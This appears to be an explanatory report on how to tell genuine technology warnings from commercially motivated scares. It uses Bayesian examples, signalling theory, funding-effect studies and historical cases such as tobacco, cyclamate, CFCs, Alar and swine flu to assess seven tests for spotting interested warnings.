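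Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. An independent expert would warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 9, so the warning raises the listener's estimate to 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for two other speakers. All the percentages are illustrative.

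| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| Seller of a rival product | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Someone the warning will cost money | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% |

A commercial rival's warning should barely change our belief, because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger. Someone who loses money by warning often keeps quiet about a real danger, but almost never invents one.

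Suppose the listener first mistakes the rival for an independent expert and later learns who he is. Her estimate of the probability of danger should fall from 47 per cent to 12. The drop only corrects her mistake, though it can feel like evidence of safety, and she has no reason to go below the 10 per cent she started with. If other evidence had already put the probability at 90 per cent, the rival's warning would raise it only to about 91.

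The same reasoning applies to denials. Suppose a manufacturer would call its product safe 95 per cent of the time if it were harmless and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Its denial should lower a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of danger only to about 9 per cent. Anyone who ignored the candy sellers' antismoking brochures because of who printed them should have ignored the cigarette makers' *Frank Statement* of 1954 for the same reason.

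A rival's silence can be more informative than his warning. If the rival in the table says nothing, the estimate falls from 10 per cent to less than 3, because he would very likely have spoken if the danger were real. This holds only if he is free to speak. The coal lobby's near-silence about reactor accidents after its 1965 truce with the Atomic Energy Commission was therefore no evidence of safety.

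Several warnings from people with the same motive also count for less than the same number of independent warnings. If ten rivals each decided separately whether to warn, and all ten did, the rule would raise a 10 per cent estimate to about 38 per cent. If all ten speak through one trade association, they have given one warning, and the estimate rises only to 12 per cent.

The third-party technique can make even an honest expert's testimony weak evidence, because sponsors can choose among experts as they can among studies. If a technology is safe and each of twenty independent experts has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, a sponsor has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one to publicise. That expert is sincere and took no instructions, but the warning should raise a prior estimate of the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to about 11.

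A financial interest matters less if the warner already held the same opinion before acquiring the interest. Edison, for example, distrusted high voltage before he became Westinghouse's rival, though the rivalry may explain how loudly he said so.

A *statement against interest*, a claim that would hurt the speaker if people believed it, is strong evidence but can still be wrong. For example, cyclamate's manufacturer commissioned the flawed rat study behind the American ban. The harm to the speaker must also be real, because a company that asks for an expensive safety rule may recover more than it spends through higher prices.

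### Talk that costs nothing

The percentages in the table are assumptions about how people behave. Economists have tried to work out what a self-interested speaker would say and how much a sensible listener should believe. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows more than the listener, pays nothing to send a message, and wants the listener to act somewhat differently than the listener would choose to. They showed that such a speaker can credibly convey only the broad range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

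In a simple case of the model, based on the version in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. An official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger deserves, and a warner always wants them 10 points stricter. The official cannot take exact figures at face value, because the warner would add 10 to each one. But the warner can credibly send two messages, "low" for dangers up to 30 and "high" for anything above.

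The official responds to each message with the average of its range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A warner who knows that the danger is 30 would like rules at 40, which is 25 points from either response, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the danger is 20, the warner wants 30 and does better by saying "low". With a bias of only 2 points, the warner could credibly use five categories. With a bias of 25 points or more, the official would learn nothing from any message.

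A seller may want a competitor's product off the market whether or not it is dangerous. Wolitzky notes that listeners learn nothing from someone who always wants the same yes-or-no decision, so a 10 per cent estimate would stay at 10 per cent. The rival's warning in the table moved the estimate slightly because liars usually risk some penalty, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the range between situations where people can lie freely and situations where they can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

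### When competing interests bring out the truth

Listeners can learn much more when they can check the evidence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory. If sellers can hide test results but cannot fake them, the seller with the best result publishes it. Buyers then think less of everyone who has published nothing, so the seller with the next-best result publishes too, and this continues until only the seller with the worst result has a reason to stay quiet.

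The same reasoning applies to a warner. An official who knew the sugar industry was paying for studies of cyclamate, but saw no strong finding from them, could have taken that as mild evidence that the sweetener was safe. Without knowing about the studies, the official could have concluded nothing from the lack of findings, which is why sponsors prefer to keep unsuccessful research private.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can depend on people who all have something to gain. An official who understands the issue and knows what each party wants may not need competing parties, since she can draw conclusions from what one of them leaves out. For an official without that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, each has a reason to publish what the other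 hides, and the official can rely on them with less knowledge and less suspicion.

Rivals can also stop opposing each other, as the coal and nuclear industries did in 1965 and the cigarette companies did when they gave up advertising tar figures.

In other cases, outsiders could not check the evidence. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how cigarette companies answered a 1981 study by Takeshi Hirayama that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. To support their argument that he had counted some smokers as non-smokers, they paid for a study in Japan, which one of their law firms managed. The article appeared in 1995 with an industry consultant as its only author and acknowledged funding from several tobacco companies. Eiji Yano, one of the industry study's original Japanese investigators, still had the data and reported in 2005 that the consultant had left some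 out and that the full set changed the conclusion.

For ten years, readers knew that tobacco money had paid for the article but could not have found the fault in it. In *Research from tobacco industry affiliated authors*, an editorial in the same journal issue as Yano's account, Chapman (2005) called for particular vigilance towards such authors. That is reasonable advice, but it took Yano's data to reveal the fault. American law has made some checking of data one-sided. In 1998 Congress gave the public a right to request data from federally funded studies, a measure that tobacco companies had promoted while trying to hide their involvement. According to Bero, it does not cover industry-funded studies.

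A large difference in money can also distort the debate. Bero points out that companies can usually sponsor, publish and criticise more research than health groups can, because this work is expensive. When the US Environmental Protection Agency drafted its report on second-hand smoke, the tobacco industry's comments included valid criticisms that led the agency to improve the report. But the sheer number of comments probably delayed its release.

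### How large is the funding effect?

The *funding effect* is the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. Researchers measure it by collecting many studies of one subject and checking whether their conclusions vary with the sponsor.

Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking in 1998 to see what predicted their conclusions, as Bero recounts. They considered each article's quality, year, diseases covered, peer-review status and links to the tobacco industry. Only industry links predicted whether a review would conclude that passive smoking was harmless. The odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for industry-linked reviews, with a confidence interval of 16 to 477.

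If one in ten independent reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about nine in ten industry reviews did, which is nine times the share, not 88 times. Even the bottom of the range would mean nearly two in three. Second-hand smoke does cause lung cancer, so the industry reviewers would have called a real danger harmless nine times in ten. They could not have called it harmless much more often if the danger had been imaginary. Their verdict should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 50 per cent to no less than about 47 per cent.

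The effect is smaller in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often, so if 60 of every 100 other studies favoured a treatment, about 76 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would. They also reported favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

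Careless methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between company studies and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Company studies did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also get a flattering result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor, which the standard checks may not catch.

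Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011), analysed 94 articles on the health risks and nutrition of GM food. Separate investigators judged the conclusions and the conflicts of interest, without seeing each other's classifications. Of the 44 articles with a conflict, 43 favoured the GM product, compared with 27 of 35 without one. The difference came from articles by authors who worked for industry, all 41 of which were favourable. Industry funding alone had no detectable effect, but only six articles had a funding conflict, and 49 did not declare their funding.

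More than three-quarters of the articles without a conflict of interest were also favourable to GM food, so a reader who excluded every study with industry ties would still find that most of the rest supported it.

### Why the association does not show which studies are wrong

If the 44 conflicted articles had been favourable at the same rate as the others, about 34 would have been favourable instead of 43. We cannot tell from the totals which nine are extra, and most of the 43 would have been favourable anyway. Those nine may still be right, because the two groups of authors may have tested different products or asked different questions.

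Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, collected 672 articles on crops that make the insect-killing Bt protein. They could determine for 579 of these whether an author worked for a GM company or the study had GM company funding. Some articles were about whether the crop controlled the pest (efficacy), and others about whether it would keep doing so as insects evolved resistance (durability). The shares below come from their counts.

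| Articles favourable to the company | With industry ties | Without industry ties |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 69% of 117 | 54% of 105 |
| Durability | 38% of 112 | 28% of 245 |
| Both topics | 54% of 229 | 36% of 350 |

About half of the articles with industry ties dealt with efficacy, where results were usually favourable, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The researchers estimate that this choice of topic explains about 7 points of the 18-point gap. An article can accurately report that a crop kills its pest without addressing resistance. If companies mostly pay for articles of that kind, the literature will make the crop look better than it is, even if every statement in those articles is true.

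Differences within each topic account for about 12 points, which overlap slightly with the 7. Bias could be the cause, for example if companies left bad results unpublished. But the good result may also have come first, since a company may prefer not to be named as the sponsor of an unfavourable study, and academics may be more willing to invite a company's scientists to be co-authors when the results are good. The companies may also have tested better crops.

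All these comparisons concern companies paying for good news about products like their own, not for bad news about a competitor's product, so how much to discount paid warnings is partly guesswork. Guillemaud and colleagues wanted to test research by opponents of GM crops, but found no researchers in their sample who had declared ties to such groups.

*Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* examined 35 studies that critics cite against GM food. All 35 declared no competing interests, yet four had ties through their authors or funding. Three of the four came from Gilles-Éric Séralini's group and were supported by an organisation funded by a foundation that backs anti-GM projects. Four studies are too few to measure the effect of such ties. The article also found no conflict in 14 of the 35, compared with at least 406 of 698 studies supporting GM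 food. But 17 of the 35 did not disclose their funding, and the count for the supporting studies came from a researcher who, as Guillemaud and colleagues note, worked for a body funded by GM companies.

Showing that a particular study is wrong takes evidence about that study. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* cites internal documents showing that Philip Morris got a reviewer it was paying to change his conclusion about second-hand smoke and sudden infant death. Bero describes another industry-funded study, which concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking. Witnesses cited it to several government agencies before congressional investigators found that its data had been altered and fabricated.

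## What tests do historians and policy analysts use?

Historians and policy analysts have no agreed checklist for telling a warranted warning from a commercial one, but seven questions recur in their work on doubt campaigns, regulatory capture, rival experts and public scares. Most are about motive and influence, so the answers can show that an alarm is strategic without showing whether the danger is real. Findings from independent investigators, and occasionally a company's private papers, provide direct evidence about the danger.

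### 1. Did the concern exist before the money?

To tell whether a company with a financial stake invented a concern, a historian needs dated evidence of who first raised it and when the company first paid anyone to repeat it. If the concern came first, the company did not invent it. For example, biologists called for caution over gene-splicing in 1974, when organic food companies had little money for politics.

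The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway built this kind of chronology in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, which has the same title as the economics paper on lobbying. They followed a few American physicists through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had run a medical research programme for the cigarette company Reynolds before he attacked the evidence on global warming. Yet Oreskes and Conway concluded that the physicists kept denying hazards mainly out of a hostility to government regulation formed during the Cold War, a motive that a historian looking only for payments would have missed.

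The timing of a concern doesn't establish whether it is correct. A sponsor can also pass this test easily by finding people who already worry about a rival's product and paying to publicize their concerns.

### 2. Is the payment disclosed, and who is really speaking?

Lawsuits against American cigarette makers made millions of pages of internal documents public. Historians such as Robert Proctor of Stanford University have used them to work out who wrote, edited and paid for statements that appeared under other people's names. Proctor helped popularise the word *agnotology* for the study of how people create and maintain ignorance.

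Useful evidence often comes from routine documents such as contracts, invoices and early drafts. Tax records, for instance, showed that a pesticide and seed trade group had paid for most of Academics Review's spending. But disclosure of a payment is not enough, because a company may announce a grant without saying who chose the subject, who saw the drafts or who decided what to leave out.

Some influence involves no payment. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses officials who deal with an industry for so long that they come to think as it does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*. Finding no payment therefore rules out only the simplest form of influence. A hidden payment shows that the sponsor expected people to discount a statement if they knew who was behind it, but it does not prove the statement false, because a sponsor might expect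 the same of a true one.

### 3. Do independent investigators, including some with opposite interests, find the same hazard?

Most people cannot evaluate a toxicologist's argument, but they may be able to judge whether to trust the toxicologist. Goldman's article *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival specialists: how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and how often they have been right before.

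Goldman shows that a warning does not always become more credible when more experts agree with it. Suppose an independent expert's warning has raised the estimated chance of a danger from 10 to 47 per cent, and a colleague then agrees with her. If he would have followed her 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, his agreement multiplies the odds by 90/90, or 1, and the estimate stays at 47 per cent. If he did his own experiment, he might agree with 90 per cent of correct warnings but only 30 per cent of mistaken ones. His agreement would then multiply the odds by 3 and raise the estimate to 73 per cent.

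In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not always true. It can fail when followers choose their leader carefully, because their choice is then some evidence that the leader knows the subject. This correction is fair, but it helps little when a sponsor has chosen the experts.

Confirmation is most convincing when it comes from investigators whose funders might have preferred another answer. EU-funded researchers, for example, found that a GM maize did not harm rats, although many European governments opposed such crops. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs that shows why the funder matters. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors.

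However, there may be no independent investigators, and when hardly anyone has looked for a danger, the absence of findings is poor evidence of safety. The makers of leaded petrol had a virtual monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s, according to *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's hazard case studies, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The chapter also reports that only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion European research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to research on their possible hazards.

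A good record of past predictions would avoid this problem, and Goldman thinks it may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone in the right city on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Warnings about cancer or climate can take decades to check this way, by which time the advice is no longer needed.

### 4. Does the proposed remedy fit the hazard, and does it bind its sponsor?

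One test is whether the rule that campaigners support would reduce the hazard they warn about, since campaigners who mainly want to hurt a competitor may be content with a rule that would not. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma argued that people resist new technologies mostly because they expect to lose something by them, and margarine is one of his cases. American dairy farmers warned that margarine was unwholesome. Congress taxed it at two cents a pound in 1886, and several states later required sellers to colour it pink. The dye only made margarine harder to sell, whereas factory inspections might have made bad margarine safer.

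A good fit is harder to recognise than a bad one, and analysts who look for capture often settle for showing that a company gained. Carpenter and Moss think this far too easy. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three things from a person who claims that an industry has captured a regulation:

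1. a definition of the public interest in the case, specific enough for evidence to count against it;
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They call this the "gold standard". They think the American case that comes closest is the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market, but even there they find the proof of intent and action incomplete. They also criticise the economist Kip Viscusi's account of limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The large mills stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and Viscusi inferred that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but rules also last because Congress finds it hard to change them or because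 the public likes them.

The first requirement is hard to apply in the cases most relevant to this report. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, that analysts could define the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed. This works when an agency has strayed from its statute, but not when critics claim that a company's fear campaign produced the statute.

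It is easier to check whether a rule binds its sponsor, but this is also easier to fake, because a company can claim that a standard its factory already meets is a sacrifice. The truck-weight limits that the eastern railroads wanted did not bind the railroads at all.

A poor fit between remedy and hazard is a reason to doubt the remedy, but it is weak evidence about the hazard and doesn't always justify repeal. Carpenter and Moss distinguish *strong capture*, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule would, from *weak capture*, which makes a rule worse but still better than none. In *corrosive capture*, an industry gets the rules that bind it weakened or left unenforced, which is what manufacturers of doubt usually want.

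### 5. Do the speaker's conduct and private documents match its public words?

When a company tells the public one thing and its managers another, the difference is evidence about both its honesty and the danger. The tobacco company Reynolds, for example, joined the industry's public denials within a year of its own chemist reporting that research tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. A company's conduct can be just as informative. Investigators can check whether it is trying to sell a product it calls dangerous, or quietly protecting its own staff from one it calls safe.

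Private papers are vivid, so it is easy to read too much into them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission would in time become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views.

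Political scientists also compare governments' public and private statements. *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, a 2009 collection edited by A. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, is about *threat inflation*, leaders' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Its central example is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 the US government published a summary of its intelligence on Iraqi weapons that left out many of the caveats and dissents in the secret version. The secret version shows that officials knew of doubts they did not make public, and that would be true even if the weapons had existed.

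Thrall and Cramer's definition is useful for judging commercial alarms because it separates whether a threat exists from how much concern it deserves. One weakness is that people who disagree about a threat will seldom agree on whose analysis is disinterested.

Historians mostly have internal company papers from industries that lost in court or had their letters stolen. Companies that avoided both may look more honest than they were, and any company whose lawyers have studied the tobacco cases will put less in writing.

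### 6. Would the alarm have spread without the industry's help?

Alarms can spread widely with little evidence and no corporate money. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, begin with the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an *availability cascade*, each person who repeats a fear makes it easier for others to call to mind, and therefore more believable. Some people repeat it because they assume others know more than they do. Others hide their doubts to avoid looking callous, which makes the fear seem more widely shared than it is. *Availability entrepreneurs* try to start cascades, and Kuran and Sunstein find them in business as well as in government, the press and campaign groups.

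Their main example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. A neighbourhood and a school were later built around the site. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming stories in the local newspaper and began going door to door. By the end of 1980 the government had moved hundreds of families away and Congress had passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund.

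In a 1999 article, Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents. In 2011, however, state health researchers reported that babies born there before the evacuation had been premature somewhat more often than expected. Either way, the alarm did not depend on funding from Hooker's competitors.

To show that an industry made a difference, analysts have to compare otherwise similar places, periods or groups with and without a campaign. This corresponds to the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Chernobyl would have frightened people even without the fossil-fuel companies, so economists had to look for the extra effect of the companies' donations and advertising. A campaign plan can also help. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted its 1989 story about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples,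 to "achieve a life of its own".

A sponsor can defeat such comparisons by working through other people, so that the outcry seems spontaneous. Even when an investigator gets an answer, it is about how the alarm spread, not how great the danger is. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, uses the theory in *Availability Cascades* to explain why so many people get worked up about the same topic. But he accepts that many important topics never start a cascade, and that the size of a cascade doesn't show how important its topic is.

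### 7. Has the accuser's own interest been examined as closely?

People who call a warning a commercial scare may have a commercial interest of their own, as Philip Morris did when its front group attacked the evidence on second-hand smoke. Accusers can be tested in the same way as the original warner, by asking who pays them, who chose the subject, and whether others can check the claim.

Readers should also check who compiled a list of past false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of *Late Lessons*, collected alleged cases of regulators overreacting and found that most came from four works. One was by Steven Milloy, who had run Philip Morris's front group. Another came from the American Council on Science and Health, which took industry money. Kuran and Sunstein cite the council's book for the studies that cleared Love Canal. The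 studies may be sound, but a reader should look them up rather than rely on the council's summary.

Critics of industry also have interests. Proctor has testified as an expert witness for smokers suing cigarette companies. Juma, whose book is sympathetic to innovators, wrote one of the GM articles that resembled Monsanto's proposals, though he says he drew on his own earlier work. In AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* questions the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture suit their own business.

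Taken too far, this question leaves people with nobody to believe. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every available expert may be biased, and suspects that this is often the case. An industry that wants to prevent change can exploit this distrust, because people who think all sides are equally corrupt are unlikely to demand action. But the interests on each side are rarely equal. An expert witness's fees are small compared with a cigarette company's sales, and when historians quote public archives, others can check their claims.

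### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Officials often have to decide before anyone can answer these questions, and analysts disagree about how cautious they should be. Supporters of the *precautionary principle* want them to act on early warnings. Governments adopted a guarded version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible harm.

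Their best argument is that officials will usually act late if they wait for the strong evidence that scientists rightly require to establish cause. The European Environment Agency notes that governments took more than forty years to act on what researchers had begun to learn about smoking in the 1940s. During such a delay, the manufacturer keeps its profits while other people bear most of the harm, so it has a strong incentive to fund efforts to create more doubt.

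Early action need not be drastic, either. In the 1970s American scientists worried that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, could form cancer-causing compounds. Rather than ban nitrites, regulators required bacon makers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical. The industry eventually cut the residue in cured meat to a fifth of its earlier level without losing the protection.

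The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took the opposing view in his 1995 book *But Is It True?*, arguing that societies already produce too much alarm. Kuran and Sunstein drew heavily on the book. Their best argument is that precautions take money and attention and can create dangers of their own. After a TWA airliner crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, rumours of terrorism led to security measures that cost American taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. The measures made flying slower and more expensive, so some travellers probably drove instead, which is more dangerous. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the strongest form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because inaction, strict regulation and everything in between carry some risk, and the principle forbids them all.

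The Alar case shows how much a warning can overstate a risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 exposed. Apple sales collapsed, growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put the risk at one in 250,000, or roughly 80 to 100 cancers among the same children. A United Nations panel thought even that estimate was too high, though other scientists still defend the original warning.

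In principle the two sides are closer than they sound. Sunstein's paralysis argument applies to rules that make innovators prove their products safe. It is much weaker against the European Environment Agency's working definition, which calls for evidence suited to each case and for weighing the drawbacks of acting as well as of waiting. The two sides still disagree about whether acting too soon or waiting too long is the more common mistake, and about which does more harm.

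Neither side's examples can settle that. Kuran and Sunstein chose cases that illustrated their theory, and joked in a footnote that they were exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. The first volume of *Late Lessons* contained only warnings that officials had missed. To fill that gap, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms. Some of their objections to the others are strong. For example, Wildavsky had called acid rain little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research programme found in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east.

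But their definition required high confidence that the danger was absent, so an alarm that was probably mistaken could still count as unresolved. They also counted only government regulation, so their figures omit any company that frightened away a competitor's customers without changing a law. That is a large omission for anyone studying fear campaigns.

They did accept one alarm as false, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented all the damage from a pandemic on that scale, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above 2 to 3.5 per cent. If it would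 have prevented half, the threshold was 4 to 7 per cent.

The agency's instructions for *Late Lessons* were to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. By that standard, Ford's decision is defensible. Forty million people were vaccinated, the outbreak never came, and the campaign itself caused some deaths, which the calculation leaves out. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, reportedly because the official in charge thought distributing the vaccine would take too long.

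## How well do the tests sort the historical cases?

The seven tests are fairly good at exposing a campaign's motives but poor at separating real dangers from false ones. Independent confirmation was best at separating them, though even that misled American officials about the sweetener cyclamate in 1969. Nobody knows how often warnings turn out to be false. Published counts range from 4 false alarms in 88 cases to 26 in 26, depending mostly on who chose the cases and set the criteria.

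Most campaigns made several claims, some true and some false, so the first table sorts claims and not campaigns.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real, or the claim greatly overstated it |
|---|---|---|
| **An interested firm paid for or directed the warning** | High-voltage wires were killing people (Edison's side). A reactor accident could cost far more than insurers would cover (coal lobby, oil dealers). Weedkiller-resistant weeds would spread (organic companies). Cigarettes harm smokers (candy sellers, smaller cigarette makers). Heavy trucks break up roads (railroads). CFCs threaten the ozone layer (DuPont, from 1986) | Only a voltage limit could make alternating current safe (Edison's side). An accident would do at least $7 billion of damage (oil dealers). GM food endangers health (organic companies). Cyclamate causes cancer (a suspicion that sugar money helped keep alive)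 |
| **No interested firm did** | Smoking causes lung cancer (researchers, 1950). CFCs destroy ozone (Molina and Rowland, 1974) | Swine flu would sweep the United States (government advisers, 1976). Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children (Natural Resources Defense Council, 1989) |

Edison's side, the oil dealers and the organic companies each appear in both halves of the top row, so anyone who completely trusted or completely dismissed one of them would have been wrong about something.

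The second table scores seven campaigns, and a "yes" counts in the warning's favour. The remedy column has two answers, first whether the remedy fitted the hazard and then whether it bound the sponsor.

| Campaign | 1. Concern older than the money | 2. Sponsor open | 3. Independent investigators agreed | 4. Remedy fitted / bound sponsor | 5. Conduct and private papers matched | 6. Would have spread anyway | 7. Critics had interests too | Danger |
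|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's side, alternating current | Partly | No | Yes | Partly / no | No | Probably | Yes | Real, overstated |
| Coal lobby and oil dealers, reactors | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly / no | Coal no, dealers unknown | Yes | Yes | Real, overstated |
| Organic companies, eating GM food | Yes | Partly | No | Partly / no | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | None found |
| Cigarette makers, other brands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No / no | No | Yes | Yes | Real |
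| Railroads, heavy trucks | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly / no | No | Unknown | Yes | Real |
| Sugar producers, cyclamate | Yes | Partly | Yes in 1969, no later | Yes / no | No | Probably | Yes | Probably none at permitted doses |
| DuPont, CFCs from 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes / yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Real |

The columns for the age of the concern, whether it would have spread anyway, and the critics' interests have no "no" entries. Companies usually find it cheaper to amplify an existing fear than to invent one, and a product worth attacking usually has an owner who will defend it. Because nearly every campaign passes these three tests, they cannot tell the campaigns apart.

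The independent confirmation test matches the verdict in the last column for every case except cyclamate. This is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because those verdicts rest largely on the same independent findings the test uses.

### Where the tests mislead

In 1889, New Yorkers could have badly misjudged the danger of the city's lighting wires by relying on the conduct of Brown, the man attacking them. In a letter to the New York Times of 18 December 1888, Brown denied that he worked or had ever worked for Edison. Three months later he was telling Edison privately that buying generators for the state's executions would tie up $7,000 to $8,000. When the New York Sun printed the stolen letters that August, he plainly failed the tests on disclosure and private papers. But this did not make the wires any safer, and the lineman John Feeks died among them that October.

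The railroads also hid their part in the campaign against trucks, and engineers' road tests later supported their complaint that trucks damaged roads. So the two campaigns that score a plain "no" for openness were both about real hazards. Two cases prove little about campaigns in general, but they show that a hidden sponsor does not prove a claim false.

Sincere warnings can also be wrong. Many people who worried about eating GM food had nothing to sell, and their motives would pass every test, but the health claims have not held up.

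DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is the clearest case of a remedy that was both self-serving and right. The company expected to sell substitutes at several times the price, and a critic in 1986 could fairly have called the limits a way of raising everyone's costs. Slides published by CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The estimate depends on modelling a world without the treaty, but even a much smaller benefit would justify the treaty.

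The cyclamate case is the most troubling because the best test, whether the investigators had a reason to invent a hazard, failed. The evidence that led to the ban came from a laboratory working for the manufacturer, which had every reason to want a different result. But the study could not show which of several chemicals had caused the tumours, so the experiment still needed to be repeated.

### How often do warnings prove false?

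In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alarms that critics had called false or excessive, and accepted four as false. They gathered the cases from the literature and from interviews with experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected danger was absent. For each case they looked for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then from a national agency, and reviewed journal articles only if neither existed. Hansen and Tickner printed the full list in their *Late Lessons* chapter.

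| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | CFCs and ozone, second-hand smoke and lung cancer, radon in homes |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Cyclamate, GM crops, mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics ignored radioactive waste |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Alar, nitrites in cured meat |
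| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only two of the four false alarms concerned a technology or manufactured product. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, which had given rats bladder cancer through a mechanism that appears not to operate in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s, though reviewers have since found irradiated food safe to eat. The other two alarms led to the 1976 swine-flu vaccinations and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before.

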